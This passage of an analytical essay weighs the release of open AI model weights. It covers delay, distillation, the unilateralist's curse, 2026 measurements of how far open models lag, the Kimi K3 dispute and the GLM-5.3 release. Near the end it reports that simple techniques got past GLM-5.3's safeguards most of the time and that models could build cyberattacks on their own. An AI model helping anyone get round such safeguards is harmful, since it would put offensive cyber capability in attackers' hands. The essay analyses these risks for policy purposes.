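Suppose the monthly harm would halve every four months as people fix the flaws that a model can exploit. About 51% of the total harm over 24 months would then fall in the first four. A four-month delay therefore gives an *r* of 0.49 instead of the simple formula's 0.83, which makes waiting the better choice with the worked example's other values.

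Whether defences improve during a delay depends on the harm. Software companies can fix a flaw once they know about it. No fix stops an image generator from depicting a real person, although lawmakers can use the delay to ban such images. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that biology would be even worse. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, a delay of a few months would achieve little on its own, but releasing the model would also do far more damage.

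### Cheaper successors

A release can also make the next model cheaper and quicker to build, because a company can start from published weights or train its own model on a strong open model's answers. A rival may therefore be building its model from earlier releases, whereas the reply assumes that the rival's model will arrive regardless. If the rival is relying on earlier releases, a developer that withholds its model increases *L* as well as removing one source of harm.

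Closed models speed up rivals too. Amodei complains that Chinese companies are training models on other models' outputs on an industrial scale, a practice called distillation. He thinks this can bring them within a few months of the best American models. Offering a model through an API therefore slows imitation less than keeping it entirely private would.

### When everyone gives the same reason

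Several developers may each decide to publish because they expect the others to. Suppose two of them have similar models and both have discovered the harmful ability in the worked example. Publishing the weights brings a benefit *b* of 10. It also causes the harm *h* of 200 unless the other developer publishes as well, in which case the harm happens anyway. If *s* is the probability that the other publishes, publishing is better when

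*b* > (1 − *s*)*h*, or *s* > 1 − *b*/*h* = 0.95.

When the harm is serious, a developer therefore has to be at least 95% sure that somebody else will release the ability. A general remark that the technology is spreading does not justify that much confidence. But if both developers are that sure, both publish, and each prediction comes true because the other developer made the same one. If each had expected the other to hold back, neither would have published and the harm would not have happened.

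The standard is easier to meet when there are many developers. If ten others each have an independent 26% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. The least worried developer then effectively makes the decision for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. A single cautious developer cannot solve it, but an agreement among developers or a law covering all of them could, because it would change what each expects the others to do.

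### How far behind open models are in 2026

Several organisations now measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

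AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models only on cybersecurity. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and had models attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It was almost seven months behind on the longer network attacks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

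The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. The most recent one on cybersecurity comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Published | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
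| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of questions and found a lag of four to six months on the public sets but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private sets are probably the better guide. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, the reverse of what Epoch AI's figures suggest.

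All these estimates are shorter than the year or more that open developers needed to match PaLM. They support the reply, because a company that withholds its best model now can expect an open equivalent within a year, possibly within a few months. But the estimates count from the day the public could use the closed model, and as Raschka points out, companies may have had equally good private models earlier.

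Models with similar scores can also differ in cost. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An open model may therefore allow more misuse than a closed model with similar scores, even before anyone removes its safeguards.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. People defending computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without the same controls.

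### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's plan to publish Kimi K3's weights turned these questions into a political dispute in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models.

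On 24 July, American technology companies published an open letter against such restrictions. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Meta, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Runway, which had helped release models in 2022. Google and OpenAI, which had kept their best models private, also signed.

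The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They give several reasons for publishing weights anyway:

- Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices.
- Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.
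- Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.
- If a few companies control all the advanced models, a single failure or break-in can affect everyone.

The last of these is an argument about power as well as safety. Kapoor and colleagues made the related point in 2024 that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, while people who hold the weights can decide for themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of projects that need this independence, such as a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

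If open weights spread power, they do so even when nobody else would have released a similar model, so this counts as a benefit of release. The benefit is hard to measure, however. Kapoor and colleagues observe that economists have barely studied the effect on competition, and that open models are unlikely to make the market for AI chips less concentrated. Many signatories also have a direct interest in open models. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that people use to run them.

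The letter's signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is where they differ most from people who accept the irreversibility argument. If people learn of a harm only after release, a rule that requires proof first can limit later models but cannot remove the one that caused it.

### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In his post, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also thought it pointless to forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, because most of those likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

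He still thought open models could be riskier than closed ones, since developers cannot easily monitor them or add safeguards, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He wanted governments to require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted them to keep advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation.

The letter's signatories believed that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely and wanted to test which was true. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they show less about how quickly hospitals or software companies will respond, so tests alone may not settle the question.

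His proposal also answers the reply better than a plea for voluntary restraint would, because if every developer has to pass the same test, none can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. But the rule works only if it covers almost every developer. Amodei accepted that even the Chinese government would have to take part, and hoped it would because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from the limits on chips and distillation, so it too has a financial interest in what it proposes.

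Mozilla reports that the American government debated banning open models and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing models for cybersecurity risks covers certain closed models but apparently not yet open ones.

### GLM-5.3 as a test of the reply

In April 2026, Anthropic began restricting access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

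On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported the company's argument that smaller security teams and open-source programmers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed developers should not control them. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

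Fasano and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, although it could also help defenders. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, compares ability directly. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

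The reply was therefore right about the outcome. Less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model almost as good at this task. But defenders used the delay to find thousands of flaws. How much this helped depends on how many of those flaws companies fixed in time and how many users installed the fixes. As the Firefox experiment showed, publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers.

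It is also too early to know how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the worst predictions, but criminals seldom reveal which tools they use, and investigators may need more than a month to identify them.

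Evidence suggests that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called that overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, much faster than a hospital can. If Papadatos is right, a few months' delay matters most to organisations that adapt slowly, such as hospitals, but they are also the least able to use the extra time.
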